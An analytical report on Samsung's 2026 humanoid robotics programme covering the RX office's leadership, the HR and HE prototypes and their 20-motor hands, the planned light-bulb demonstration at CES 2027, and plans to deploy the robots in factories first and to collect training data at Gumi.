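Several English-language articles name Lee Dong-kun as the head instead. On 21 July Shaik wrote that Lee would head the unit and that Roh would "oversee it personally". ICT Business said that Lee "will lead the RX unit", and on 30 November Matei still described it as led by Lee under Roh's supervision. Lee actually heads the Robotics Strategy Team, which is part of the office, as Verdict correctly reports.

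### How the mix-up arose

The English wording of Samsung's announcement probably caused the confusion. GDN Online, summarising the company's statement, describes a unit "reporting directly to the chief executive", which in English normally means that someone else runs it. The only person the article names is Lee, who "will head the Robotics Strategy Team", so a hurried reader could take Lee for the head of the whole unit. Quartz (2026) kept the two jobs apart but wrote that Roh would "oversee" the division, which leaves open whether he heads it. Korean reports also place the office directly under the chief executive, but several add that he runs it himself.

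Lee's Korean rank is *busajang*, one step below president, but English translations make his position harder to judge. Financial News calls him a "vice president" and The Korea Times an "executive vice president". Hyung Seung-yong and Koo Dong-han, who lead engineering groups, hold the lower rank of *sangmu*, also translated as "vice president".

Of the people whose jobs in the office Samsung has announced, Lee is therefore the most senior after Roh. He may well spend more time on the office's work than Roh, but there are no reports that the engineers answer to him.

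### Roh's career in phones

Samsung's *Appointment of New Chief Executive Officer* (2025) lists Roh's senior posts since 2011, none of which was in robotics. He first led a team developing new kinds of mobile products, then took on product strategy as well, and from 2017 to 2020 ran research and development for the mobile business. He took over the whole business in January 2020.

He has a strong record in phone products and sales. Launch-year sales of the Galaxy S series rose from just over 20 million for the S20 to the high 40 millions recently, according to Kwon and Park (2026), in *MX 지휘봉 넘긴 노태문 "여러분과 함께한 것은 영광이자 자랑"*. The S20 is a somewhat low baseline, because it went on sale in March 2020, just as the pandemic was closing shops. Samsung also credited him with "spearheading new smartphone markets" through AI phones and foldable phones, Reuters reported in Fidelity's *Samsung Elec appoints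 mobile chief as interim head of consumer and smartphone*.

Foldable phones are the most relevant part of this record. Samsung had to make the hinge, a fragile moving part, thin, durable and cheap enough for mass production. A humanoid robot has dozens of joints that need the same kind of work. Roh also ran the business that makes phones at Gumi, the site of the planned data factory, so he should know which jobs there are hard to automate. But his work on phones gave him little experience with machines that can injure someone if they fall over.

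Roh became acting head of the DX Division in April 2025, after the death of his predecessor, Han Jong-hee, and got the job permanently that November.

### Lee's record at Hyundai

Lee joined Samsung's planning team in May 2026 from Hyundai Motor Group, where he led robotics strategy. Reports disagree about his connection with Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker that Hyundai owns. The Korea Times says he led strategy at both companies, and ICT Business says he had a leading role in shaping robotics at Boston Dynamics. The Investor and Stanciuc say his job at Hyundai included directing Boston Dynamics, and Park likewise says he oversaw its operating strategy while at Hyundai. He probably supervised Boston Dynamics on Hyundai's behalf, and none of these reports credits him with designing a robot.

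That experience should still be useful to Samsung, which has yet to sell a humanoid. When Hyundai took control of Boston Dynamics in 2021, the company was famous for videos of running and jumping robots but had sold few machines. It has since sold Spot, a four-legged inspection robot, and Stretch, which unloads boxes from trucks, while continuing to develop the Atlas humanoid. Anyone who oversaw its strategy should have learned how much time and money it takes to get from a good demonstration to a paying customer.

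Lee's performance in the job is hard to judge because no report links him to a particular decision. He also can't bring Hyundai's confidential plans or designs with him. He had been at Samsung for about six months when it reportedly showed its board a prototype in late November, so his influence is more likely to show in the roadmap than in that robot.

### Two professors and their research

Samsung also announced that two professors would join the office. Kim Hyoun-jin teaches aerospace engineering at Seoul National University and works on the guidance and control of robots and drones. Kim Ui-kyum teaches mechanical engineering at Ajou University and designs robot hands.

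Kim Hyoun-jin, who publishes as H. Jin Kim, worked on reinforcement learning for real machines long before it became common in robotics. With Andrew Ng, Michael Jordan and Shankar Sastry, she wrote *Autonomous Helicopter Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2003). The researchers recorded a human pilot flying a small helicopter for a few minutes, used the data to build a simulator, and trained a controller in it. On the real helicopter, the controller hovered more steadily than the pilot had and also flew manoeuvres from a model helicopter competition. Developers now train walking robots in much the same way, with far more computing power.

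In 2013 she and two colleagues, Suseong Kim and Seungwon Choi, published *Aerial Manipulation Using a Quadrotor with a Two DOF Robotic Arm*. When a drone extends an arm, its centre of gravity shifts and the drone tilts. The researchers modelled the drone and arm as one system so the controller could account for how each affected the other. Their drone picked up an object and delivered it. A humanoid reaching for a box has a similar problem, although it can also push against the floor with its feet.

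Kim Ui-kyum's best-known work is a robotic hand that he and colleagues described in *Integrated Linkage-Driven Dexterous Anthropomorphic Robotic Hand* (2021). It has 20 joints, which move in 15 independent ways. The motors sit inside the hand and move the fingers through small rigid rods, so the hand needs no cables or forearm motors and can be bolted to an ordinary robot arm. It weighs 1.1 kilograms and is 218 millimetres long. A fingertip can press with a force of 34 newtons, roughly the weight of 3.5 kilograms. The hand has touch sensors, and in tests it used everyday tools such as scissors and tweezers.

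He had earlier worked on measuring touch. *Force Sensor Integrated Surgical Forceps for Minimally Invasive Robotic Surgery* (2015) describes forceps with sensors in the jaws that measure how hard they grip and pull. A robot fitting small phone parts needs similar information from its fingertips.

The hand on Samsung's prototype reportedly has its motors at the finger joints instead, so it is not simply a copy of the 2021 hand. Rods let designers put larger motors in the palm, while motors at the joints need fewer linking parts. Samsung may have hired Kim Ui-kyum to improve its design or develop an alternative. It recruited him so recently that he is unlikely to have designed the current prototype's hand.

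It is unclear whether the professors have started. Park wrote on 22 July that they had joined, but Kwon wrote a day later that they were due to join. On 10 August, Money Today (2026) still described Kim Ui-kyum as "set to join". Kris Hauser, however, was already speaking publicly in September as the head of a robotics lab at the office.

None of these reports says whether the two will work at Samsung full time, take leave from their universities or advise the company while continuing to teach. The terms matter because a professor who visits once a week can help engineers choose between two designs for a hand, but running the team that builds it is a full-time job.

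### What happened to Oh Jun-ho

Before July 2026, Oh Jun-ho was the public face of Samsung's humanoid work. He created HUBO, co-founded Rainbow Robotics and headed the Future Robotics Office. Born in 1954, he studied mechanical engineering at Yonsei University and earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley.

Samsung invited Oh Junho to CES in January 2025, a week after it created the office. Asia Economy's *Samsung Robot Future Leader Oh Junho Heads to Las Vegas, USA* reported that he was expected to meet Han Jong-hee there to discuss humanoids. Han, under whom Samsung created Oh's office, died that March, less than three months after it opened.

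In February 2026 Oh became president of the Korea AI & Robot Industry Association, which has about 340 member companies. In his first speech, reported by IFR, he presented the appointment as Samsung's as well as his own, saying the industry expected a global technology leader to take responsibility for Korea's robotics. IFR described him as an adviser as well as head of the office.

Five months later the RX office absorbed the Future Robotics Office, whose post of head was eliminated. Reports of the new office's launch name Roh, Lee and the two professors, but don't mention a role for Oh. Samsung does not appear to have announced his departure, and he may have stayed on as an adviser, but his current position is unknown.

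The change does not necessarily mean that Samsung was unhappy with Oh's work. Oh, now 72, is a robot designer, and Samsung wanted the new office to build a business. But few people in Korea know as much about making a two-legged robot walk, and losing his advice shortly before the company's first humanoid demonstration would hurt the project. If Koo's engineers worked under Oh in the old office, they may have learned enough from him to manage without him.

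### The November appointments

On 20 November Samsung handed the phone business to Choi Won-joon, a former Qualcomm engineer who had been its chief operating officer since 2025. Roh kept his other posts, and Samsung said the change would give him more time for new businesses such as robotics.

A less flattering explanation is that phones had started losing money. Lee Seung-woo (2026), in *삼성 DX '분업'… 최원준 갤럭시 새 수장, 노태문은 로봇 집중*, reported that the mobile business had lost money for two quarters in a row. Kwon and Park reported that the phone and network businesses together lost 600 billion won in the third quarter on sales of 37.7 trillion won. In his farewell message, Roh told staff that soaring component prices had made the year difficult.

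The losses are a poor explanation for the whole change, though they may have influenced its timing. Jun Young-hyun gave up the memory business on the same day, amid record profits. Rising memory prices, which Roh did not control, also caused much of the damage to the phone business. A board that had lost confidence in him would probably not have left him in charge of the entire consumer division.

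Four days later, Samsung promoted Hyung and Koo to *sangmu* for their work on actuators and on walking and control. Park reported that Hyung's work had laid the groundwork for selling manufacturing robots and humanoids.

Promotions in the DX Division fell from 92 to 61 that year, while the chip division's rose from 69 to 70, according to inews24. Hyung and Koo received two of DX's 38 promotions to *sangmu*. That is a good result for a four-month-old office with no reported sales, and it suggests that Samsung was willing to protect robotics from cuts elsewhere in the division.

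The promotions are weaker evidence of which parts of the robot matter most. Samsung rewarded work on joints and walking, although Roh had singled out hands as a priority. But promotions reward past work, and Money Today had reported in August that Samsung's whole-body control was at a significant level. Samsung may have recruited Kim Ui-kyum because it had less expertise in hands. Hyung's actuator work could also include the finger motors.

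### A chief executive's time

Stanciuc argues that giving robotics direct access to the chief executive has "removed the usual excuses about competing internal priorities". That access has at least made conflicts over priorities easier to settle within the DX Division. Roh can also defend the office's budget in meetings that an ordinary research head would not attend.

Roh still has competing priorities. He is responsible for all five DX businesses and helps run the company. Choi now manages the phone business, but it remains part of Roh's division, and Roh promised its staff that he would continue to help with its problems. If the phone business loses another 600 billion won in a quarter, he will have to deal with that before robotics.

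If Roh could spare one day a week for the RX office, he would have time to choose a battery supplier, approve a factory trial or back an acquisition, but not to settle the daily disagreements between the people designing the joints, the hands and the software, particularly in the weeks before CES. When Roh took on the DX Division in 2025, Samsung made Choi chief operating officer of the phone business, a new post. It has not announced an equivalent for the RX office. Lee is senior enough for such a post, but his stated job is strategy.

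Roh is probably the right person to run the office while it needs to secure people, money and access to factories. He will be less suited to the job as the work turns to building and maintaining robots, unless he appoints a full-time deputy with authority over the engineers.

Roh's position as a chief executive also protects the office. Park reported that people inside Samsung expect tougher management reviews of its less profitable businesses in 2027, and the RX office has only costs to report. If Roh eventually lost his job over falling profits in phones and appliances, the office would lose its leader and main defender.

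## The humanoid, from first demonstration to CES 2027

Roh watched a humanoid robot demonstration less than three weeks after Samsung announced the RX office. MoneyToday's *'Snap, Click' Samsung Robot Unveiled..No Tae-moon Inspects It Personally* reported on 10 August 2026 that the office had held its first demonstration for executives at the Seoul R&D Campus. ("No" is another spelling of Roh.) The robot performed various movements and reportedly took photographs with a camera. MoneyToday described the event four days later as a closed-door session.

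Taking a photograph is a reasonable early test for a robot hand. Several fingers have to hold the camera and keep it from tilting while another presses the button. The task is still much easier than assembly work, because the camera doesn't have to fit into anything. Neither article mentions whether the robot picked up the camera by itself or under a person's control.

Work on the robot must have begun before the RX office was created, because 20 days is too short to design and build a working humanoid. Money Today credits much of the work on the hands to the Hand Lab in the former Future Robotics Office. It also reports that industry experts thought the hands had advanced a long way since Bot Handy, though Bot Handy is a low standard because it never got beyond prototypes.

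### The board's visit

Directors went to the same campus on Thursday 26 November for a demonstration that lasted about 90 minutes. Kim lists five of them: Cho Hye-kyung, Heo Eun-nyeong, Kim Jun-sung, Lee Hyuk-jae and the board's chairman, Shin Je-yoon. Roh and Yoon Jang-hyun, the DX Division's chief technology officer, also attended. The robot showed that it could control its whole body and pick up and handle objects, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose report appeared in The Express Tribune.

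Cho, a former president of the Korea Robotics Society, reportedly asked at each stage what unique technical advantages Samsung had. It was a good question, because several companies already have humanoids that can walk and pick things up. Samsung could have pointed to its hands, its experience mass-producing small mechanical parts, or its factories as a source of training data. Of these, only the hands could have shown much of an advantage in a 90-minute demonstration. The press accounts don't include the answers.

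Park (2026), in *삼성·LG 휴머노이드 CES 출격…'일하는 로봇' 경쟁 본격화*, reports that Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, also watched a demonstration and seemed pleased. He isn't on Kim's list for 26 November, so he may have gone on another day.

### From the first reports to Las Vegas

News of the board's visit came out on Sunday 29 November. Reuters cited one unnamed person, and Kim cited industry sources. Edaily, a Korean business newspaper, reported that afternoon that Samsung had focused on a hand that can turn a part or adjust its grip on it after picking it up. The reports agree, but they appeared within hours of each other and may have come from the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

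Samsung plans to ship the robot to the United States in mid-December for final preparations, according to a report by the Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, relayed by The Korea Daily. CES runs from 6 to 9 January, so the engineers would have about three weeks. They could keep changing the software, but a new finger or gearbox would be risky. They would also have to check the cameras under the exhibition hall's lights, because glare can hide the edge of an object.

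LG plans to present its own humanoid on 5 January, the day before the show opens. Park reported that the invitation shows CLOiD, which had wheels at CES 2026, standing on two legs. Samsung is therefore unlikely to stand out just because its robot can walk, which gives it another reason to draw attention to the hands.

### Two robots called HR and HE

Samsung may bring two humanoids. On the afternoon of 30 November, the Korean business site Newsway named them as HR, an industrial robot, and HE, a robot for research and entertainment. Matei reported the names in English about seven hours later. On 8 December, *전구 갈아 끼우는 삼성 첫 휴머노이드⋯CES서 '손기술' 승부수* (Hwang, 2026) gave the full names as "Human Reference" and "Humanoid Extreme".

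Samsung has not announced either name. Park reported on 1 December that the company had yet to decide what to call its humanoid, so HR and HE are probably internal labels. "Reference" presumably means a standard design with human proportions, and "Extreme" presumably means a machine for testing the limits of a robot's movement. This reading fits Hwang's description of HR as a robot for manufacturing and logistics and HE as one for research on whole-body motion.

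A Yonhap news agency article in The Korea Herald describes the pair differently, citing industry officials who spoke of a fairly compact robot for complex tasks and a human-sized one that can exert more force. HR must be the human-sized one, since according to Hwang it is 176 centimetres tall and weighs 75 kilograms. HE would then be the compact robot, although "complex tasks" doesn't fit well with a machine for studying whole-body motion.

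The officials may have meant complex movements, such as jumps and quick turns, which suit a smaller robot better. A robot scaled down to 70% in every dimension weighs about a third as much as the full-size one and hits the floor with about a quarter of the energy when it falls, so engineers can let it fail more often. This would reconcile the accounts, but one of them could also be wrong.

An unnamed Samsung official, the source closest to the company in any of the reports, told Yonhap that Samsung "could potentially unveil both robots at CES 2027". The details below are mostly about HR, the model that Samsung reportedly wants to put in factories.

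### Twenty motors in a hand

Each hand has 20 motors, according to The Korea Daily and Hwang. This lets the robot move many finger joints separately. A simpler hand may use one motor to curl a whole finger, which is fine for holding a box but makes it hard to roll a screw between finger and thumb.

The disadvantage of having 40 motors is that there is more to build, control and repair. If each motor had a 1% chance of failing in a year, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one failed. Each motor also needs wiring and produces heat in a small space, and a neural network has to learn to coordinate them all.

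Reports differ on how the motors move the fingers. Kim writes that actuators connect directly to each finger joint. In August, MoneyToday reported that Samsung was developing a tendon-based system, in which cables pull the fingers. Hwang found a Samsung patent application, published in the United States in October 2026, that also describes a cable-driven hand. In that design, each finger contains several rigid frames and pulleys, and a motor bends or straightens the finger by changing the length of a cable. If something knocks the finger, the joint gives way and then returns to its position. The thumb has a separate rotating joint so it can meet the other fingers.

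Motors at the joints give direct control but limited force. For a fingertip to press with 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar, 8 centimetres from the knuckle, the knuckle needs a torque of 0.8 newton-metres. A motor small enough to fit there might produce 0.004 newton-metres, so it would need a gear ratio of at least 200 to 1. A ratio that high would make a light touch harder to detect, and a hard knock could break the gear teeth.

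Cables avoid that problem because they allow larger motors to sit outside the fingers. The patented joint that yields to a knock would also be useful in a factory, where hands regularly bump into trays and fixtures. But the controller has to allow for cable stretch, since a cable that lengthens by a millimetre leaves the finger slightly short of where the motor's position indicates.

It is unclear which system the prototype uses. The patent application doesn't settle the question, because companies patent many designs they never build, and Samsung may have changed this one since filing. The United States usually publishes applications about 18 months after the first filing, so Samsung probably filed this one by spring 2025, long before it created the RX office. Kim's article is also a machine translation, so "directly connected" might mean only that every joint has its own motor, wherever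 that motor sits. Without better evidence, a cable-driven hand seems at least as likely as one with motors inside the fingers. The robot's appearance at CES may help, since 20 motors are hard to hide in a slim hand and a thick forearm would suggest cables.

### How it compares with other hands

Samsung's motor count does not put it clearly ahead of its rivals. In late 2024 Tesla showed a hand with 22 degrees of freedom for its Optimus humanoid. 1X Technologies, an American humanoid maker in which Samsung has invested, gave the same figure for its NEO robot's hand in 2025. Hand designs change quickly, so both figures may be out of date.

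| Hand | Motors or degrees of freedom | How the fingers move |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung prototype | 20 motors | Motors at the joints or cables; reports disagree |
| Tesla Optimus, 2024 hand | 22 degrees of freedom | Cables from motors in the forearm |
| 1X NEO, 2025 | 22 degrees of freedom | Cables |
| Kim Ui-kyum's research hand, 2021 | 15 degrees of freedom | Rods from motors inside the hand |

The figures are not exactly comparable, because a hand can have more moving joints than motors. They also leave out much of what makes a hand useful, such as fingertip force. Kim Ui-kyum's hand has the fewest independent movements in the table, but its fingertip force of 34 newtons has been public since 2021. No such figure is available for Samsung's prototype.

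Hwang reports that HR has sensors in its fingertips that help it control its grip, but doesn't say how sensitive they are. Figure AI, another company in which Samsung has a small stake, said in 2025 that the fingertips of its Figure 03 robot could detect a force equal to the weight of three grams. To judge whether Samsung's hand is better than the others, an engineer would need to know its fingertip force, sensitivity and speed, and how many grips it can make before something breaks.

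### Hinges, a display and two batteries

Samsung's experience with foldable phones is a more distinctive advantage. Kim reports that the hands use precision machining and assembly methods Samsung developed to mass-produce phone hinges. That experience could make the hands cheaper and more consistent if Samsung ever builds them in large numbers, though it matters less for a few prototypes.

But a robot finger has to withstand more wear than a phone hinge. Samsung rated several of its earlier foldable phones for 200,000 folds, enough for more than five years at 100 a day. A finger that bends once every five seconds reaches 200,000 bends in under 12 days of continuous work. It also has to carry a load as it moves, whereas the hinge only supports part of a phone. Samsung's methods should help make the joints precise, but the joints' durability needs to be tested separately.

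The robot also has a flexible display on its exterior, which shows its status and helps it communicate with people. The Korea Daily reports that the display is on the face and is an OLED panel from Samsung Display. A flexible panel can follow the curve of a head and, if its surface is plastic, is less likely to shatter than glass. A factory worker could see at a glance whether the robot was charging, waiting or about to move. A few coloured lights could show much of the same information with less power and fewer parts to break, so the display probably matters more for how the robot looks at CES than for how well it works.

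The robot's two swappable battery packs reportedly come from Samsung SDI and are meant to keep it running 24 hours a day. Because the packs can be swapped, a single charge need not last that long. If each pack lasted two hours, the robot would use 12 charges a day. To always have a full pack ready, it would need at least one spare and a charger that could refill a pack in about two hours.

Swapping avoids stopping for a long charge, but it adds weight and moving parts. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, two one-kilowatt-hour packs would weigh 10 kilograms, more than an eighth of HR's reported weight. Connectors and latches wear out after many swaps. If the robot completed 99% of its swaps, it would fail about once every eight days and might need someone to help. The Korea Daily, relaying JoongAng's account, does not specify whether the packs use SDI's solid-state cells or ordinary lithium-ion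 ones.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes camera modules and sensors that would suit a humanoid, according to MoneyToday, but none of these reports says that the prototype contains them. Even the evidence for the Samsung Display and SDI parts comes from JoongAng's reporting. Chinese export controls may make buying within the group more attractive. Park reported that China will require export licences for some walking robots and their key parts, software and technology from 29 December. How much this matters to Samsung depends on whether the robot contains Chinese motors, gears or sensors, which is not public.

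### Why screw in a light bulb?

Replacing a light bulb is the most demanding task reportedly planned for CES, because each stage depends on a different combination of senses. The robot is also expected to sort objects, hand them over and perform a "finger dance", moving its fingers one at a time. The dance would show that the joints can move separately, but a robot can do it by replaying recorded movements, without seeing or touching anything.

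First, the robot has to find the bulb and the socket. Depth cameras have trouble with clear glass because light passes through it or bounces off at an angle. An opaque white bulb would be easier to find.

Next, it has to grip the bulb, which takes very little force. A 50-gram bulb weighs about half a newton, so if the friction coefficient between fingertip and glass is 0.5, the fingers need to squeeze with a total of about one newton.

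The robot then brings the bulb to the socket and lines up the threads. The standard American household bulb has a base 26 millimetres wide, and its thread rises about 3.6 millimetres per turn. If the bulb is tilted, the threads can cross and jam. The hand and bulb now block much of the cameras' view, so the robot has to feel for the correct position. People often turn a bulb backwards until they feel it drop into the thread, then turn it forwards. A robot could do the same if its wrist or fingertips could detect the small drop.

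Turning the bulb needs much more grip than holding it. If the last part of the turn takes a torque of 0.3 newton-metres and the fingers hold the bulb 3 centimetres from its centre, they must push sideways with a total of 10 newtons. With the same friction as before, they have to squeeze with about 20 newtons to avoid slipping, twenty times as much as for holding the bulb. Squeezing that hard from the start would risk breaking the glass, but if the robot never tightened its grip, its fingers would slide around the bulb.

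The hand must also move 3.6 millimetres toward the socket with each turn, or it will pull against the thread. If the bulb needs three full turns and the robot can twist it only 90 degrees at a time, it has to make 12 twists, letting go and gripping again between them. A wrist that can rotate without limit would make the task easier by avoiding the repeated gripping, but it wouldn't make the fingers more skilful.

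Finally, the robot has to detect from the rising resistance that the bulb is fully in, stop turning, and let go without loosening it. A jammed thread also increases resistance, but the number of turns and the distance the bulb has moved help tell the two apart.

Installing bulbs was one of the weaker tasks for T-Rex, the robot model from NVIDIA and Panasonic, which suggests that the task is difficult, though The Korea Daily does not give the score. If Samsung's robot installs a bulb at CES, that would not show that it is better than T-Rex. Researchers normally count successes over many attempts, while a trade show audience might see a single attempt, with a bulb and socket that the engineers have practised with for weeks.

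Samsung could make the demonstration more convincing by letting a visitor move the socket or hand the robot an unfamiliar bulb. It could also say whether anyone is controlling the robot remotely. If someone is, success would still show that the hands are capable, but the operator would be supplying much of the vision and judgement that make the task difficult.

### What the training claims leave out

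Samsung reportedly combines imitation with practice in simulation, which is usual for humanoids and so doesn't show what, if anything, is special about its approach. Samsung could plausibly teach the bulb task by recording people as they guide the robot's hands, then using simulation to practise recovering from mistakes such as a tilted bulb. The reports do not specify whether Samsung does this or how many recordings it has.

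A five-fingered hand makes imitation easier because an operator can wear a glove that measures each finger, and software can move the matching robot finger. With a two-fingered gripper, someone first has to work out a different way to do the job. The match is never perfect, because the robot's fingers differ from the operator's in length and range of movement. Unless the glove pushes back on the operator's fingers, the operator can't feel how hard the robot is gripping, which they need to know when handling the bulb.

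Samsung will have to record touch as well as movement to teach the robot to handle a glass properly. Two attempts can look the same on camera even though one grips the glass safely and the other nearly breaks it. If the recordings include fingertip forces, the network can learn to squeeze harder when the glass slips slightly.

The Gumi data factory probably contributed little to the current robot. Kim says Samsung was still setting up the site in late November, when the company was already showing the prototype to its board. The skills the robot shows at CES will therefore probably come mostly from work at the Seoul laboratories, and may reveal little about how quickly Samsung can teach it a new job once the data factory is running.

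### What Samsung has confirmed

Samsung has been much more open about its plans for humanoids than about this robot. It declined to comment on the Reuters report, and most of the specifications come from unnamed sources.

| | Confirmed by Samsung | Reported from unnamed sources | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES 2027 | Nothing about a humanoid | First public showing, perhaps of two models | Whether the tasks will be live and autonomous |
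| Hands | A priority for its robots; a patent application for a cable-driven design | 20 motors each, with touch sensors in the fingertips | Drive system used, fingertip force and sensitivity |
| Body | Nothing specific | HR is 176 cm tall and weighs 75 kg, with two swappable batteries | HE's size, walking speed and how much either robot can lift |
| Performance | Hauser's view that factories need 99.99% success | Photography, handling objects and a planned light-bulb task | Speed, success rate and time between repairs |
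| Sales | Factories first, with homes a longer-term aim | No price or date | Price, production cost and launch date |

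## The plan to use the robots in factories first, to 2030

Roh told shareholders in March 2026 that Samsung plans to use its humanoids in its own plants before it sells any, and to introduce them to homes last. Financial News reports that Samsung would use data from the first robots to develop more intelligent, multipurpose ones for sale.

Using the robots in factories before homes makes sense because factories are easier places for them to work. The floors are flat, the lighting is constant, the same parts arrive every day, and the people nearby are trained adults. If a robot drops a part, the loss is usually limited to that part.

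Reports differ slightly about the middle of the sequence. ETNews and the newspaper Segye Ilbo list sales of industrial robots to other companies as the second step, while Kim lists homes and service industries directly after Samsung's own sites. Kim's version is probably just a shorter description of the same plan.

Only the first step has a date. Newsway reported that the DX Division would run proof-of-concept trials in manufacturing and logistics in 2027, and the Korean news service Newspim pointed to phone and television production in the second half of that year. These trials test whether a robot can do a job at all, so they could involve only a handful of robots.

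On 27 October, Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, visited the RX office for a briefing and demonstration. inews24 reported that the humanoid was meant to lift heavy objects, assemble parts precisely and plug in wires. It added that Roh had said in January that Samsung was already running a test programme for robots on production lines.

### Samsung SDS may reach outside customers first

Samsung SDS, the group's listed IT services company, is also trying to sell robots to factories. *Samsung to Replace Production Lines with Robots* (Han, 2026) reports that SDS set up an "RX Business Team" and an "RX Execution Team" in June 2026. At SDS, RX stands for "Robotics Transformation", and these teams are separate from Roh's office.

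SDS will start with the Samsung group's manufacturers, for which it has built more than 1,000 production lines, and give priority to lines that depend heavily on manual work. It also wants to sell to about 430 outside companies that already use its factory software. In 2027 it plans to launch a platform that controls robots from different makers, plans their routes and redirects them when one breaks down.

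SDS could therefore end up selling Samsung's humanoid, but it already has other suppliers. Its partners include Rainbow Robotics and Walden Robotics, which was founded by researchers from the Toyota Research Institute, and it plans to use hands from a Chinese maker, Wuji, for delicate work. Hands are supposed to be the RX office's speciality, so SDS's choices will help show whether a customer with alternatives prefers Samsung's hands.

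### What Samsung promised for 2030

On 1 March 2026, Samsung Electronics (2026) announced that it would turn all its manufacturing operations into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. Software agents would plan production, predict when machines needed repair and coordinate deliveries, from the arrival of materials to the shipment of finished products. Engineers would test changes on digital twins before making them on a real line.

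The announcement lists four kinds of robot. Operating Robots would run lines and look after facilities, Logistics Robots would move materials, Assembly Robots would do precise work, and Environmental Safety Robots would monitor places that are dangerous or hard for people to reach. Samsung said it was "progressively introducing humanoid and task-specialized robotics across its production lines".

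The plan is a weak promise about humanoids. It includes no number of robots and no date by which a plant will have one, and it does not specify which of the four kinds would look like a person. A logistics robot could be a self-driving cart, and an assembly robot could be an arm bolted to a bench. Samsung could meet its 2030 target without any humanoids, as long as AI ran the plants.

Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Transform All Plants into AI Autonomous Factories by 2030* (2026) makes the plan sound bolder, saying that humanoid manufacturing robots will gradually enter "all manufacturing processes". The difference may come from translation, so Samsung's own English wording is safer to rely on.

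The target also predates the RX office by more than four months. The announcement quoted Lee Young-soo, head of Global Technology Research, whose job is to make production work. A production engineer who can choose between a humanoid and a cheaper machine should choose the cheaper one.

### The chip plants have their own robot team

Samsung's chip business has separate plans. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) describes a video that Song Yong-ho, head of the chip division's AI centre, showed at an Nvidia conference in March. In the video, when a machine gives an abnormal signal, a self-driving cart brings parts to a waiting humanoid, which takes them and inspects the machine. Song said the system reduced recovery time to about a third of its previous level. Since the humanoid appeared in a "roadmap" video, this figure is unlikely to come from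 humanoids at work.

By late November, the DS Division had a Robotics Team led by executive vice president Lee Seok-won, ETNews reported. Chip plants already move wafers automatically, but people still maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the buildings. The team plans to choose outside robot companies as partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into the plants from 2028. Several Korean companies were preparing to compete for the work.

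The chip division, which earns almost all of Samsung's profit, would be an excellent first customer for the RX office, but it is looking for robots elsewhere. It may still buy Roh's humanoid later. For now, the plan mainly covers the factories Roh already runs.

### How a data factory teaches a robot a job

Samsung has not published the procedure it will use at Gumi, but the usual steps are well known. Suppose the job is to push a cable's plug into a socket on a television's circuit board.

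An operator wearing sensor gloves records the task by steering the robot's hands through it. If the system captures camera images, joint positions and fingertip forces 30 times a second, a 20-second attempt produces 600 sets of readings. The operator varies the cable's starting position, and colleagues change the lighting or swap the board, because a thousand nearly identical recordings would teach the robot little about handling a bent cable.

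People or software label each attempt by marking where it begins and ends, whether it worked, and when the robot moved from one stage to the next, such as from lifting the plug to lining it up. They also attach a written instruction. A plug can look fully inserted while sitting half a millimetre too high, so someone may need to test the connection before labelling the attempt a success. If they mistake a failure for a success, the network learns to imitate the failure.

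Engineers train a neural network to imitate the recordings, and can add practice in simulation with the cable and board in thousands of new positions. They hold back some recordings to test the network on examples it hasn't seen. A good result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the robot can do the job, because its errors can still accumulate once it moves by itself.

**Testing on a line.** The robot then works on a copy of the line, and later on a real one with a person ready to take over. Proving that it is reliable takes a long time. As a rule of thumb, if a robot makes *n* attempts without a failure, its failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Hauser said that factories want less than one failure in 10,000 attempts. To show that, the robot would need about 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At 20 seconds each, these would take 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, and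 any failure would make the test longer.

When the robot gets stuck, the operator takes control and finishes the job. The recording of this includes examples of recovery, which ordinary demonstrations lack. Engineers add these recordings to the training data, train again, and repeat the tests to check whether the new version has become worse at something else.

The last step slows down as the robot improves, because there are fewer failures to learn from. In 10,000 attempts, a robot with a 99% success rate fails about 100 times, and one with a 99.99% success rate fails about once. A company then needs many robots doing the same job to find the remaining faults in a reasonable time.

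### Data and production at Gumi

The data factory is one part of a larger project at Gumi. Roh said in July that Samsung would invest about 60 trillion won in the southeastern Yeongnam region, Quartz reported. Of that, 19 trillion won is for Gumi, where Samsung and Samsung SDS will build computing infrastructure for physical AI and facilities to make humanoids. The Gumi investment is about one and a half times what the DX Division earned in 2025. It includes a data centre, so the amount for robots alone is unknown.

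SDS started building the data centre in the autumn, and it will begin operating in 2029, according to *로봇 생산은 구미, 연산·관제는 SDS…삼성 휴머노이드 사업 밑그림* (Lee Seung-woo, 2026). Until then, Samsung will have to train its robots on computers elsewhere, which should be possible because recordings are easy to move.

Progress on the data factory is harder to establish. In late October, inews24 wrote that Samsung was going to build it and the production base. A month later, Kim wrote that Samsung was establishing a data factory and a "manufacturing pilot line". Neither article reports that anyone had begun recording at the data factory. The "pilot line" could be a small line for making robots or a line where robots practise making phones. The plan to produce humanoids at Gumi makes the former somewhat more likely.

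The location fits government policy as well as Samsung's needs. In June, *새만금·대경권 양대 축으로 AI로봇 글로벌 3강으로 키운다* (Ryu, 2026) reported that the government wanted South Korea to be one of the world's top three countries in AI robots by 2030. The government plans to expand robot production in two regions, one of which is Daegu and North Gyeongsang, where Gumi is located.

Samsung has not published how big its data factory is, how many robots it has or how many hours of data it plans to collect. LG Electronics has disclosed more about its own data factory, which is in Umyeon-dong, the same Seoul neighbourhood as the RX office (Hwang, 2026, *LG전자, '로봇 두뇌' 키우는 데이터팩토리 본격 가동*). The site has 10,000 square metres of floor space, with mock homes and a reconstruction of part of LG's washing machine plant in Tennessee. Robots there carry, stack and assemble parts. LG planned to have hundreds of robots on the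 site and 100,000 hours of data by the end of 2026, and about 500,000 hours by the end of 2027.

LG's total combines real recordings with simulated data made using Nvidia's software. Even without simulation, LG could supply the extra 400,000 hours in 2027 if it had 300 robots each recording for a little over five hours a day on 250 days. The target therefore looks achievable.

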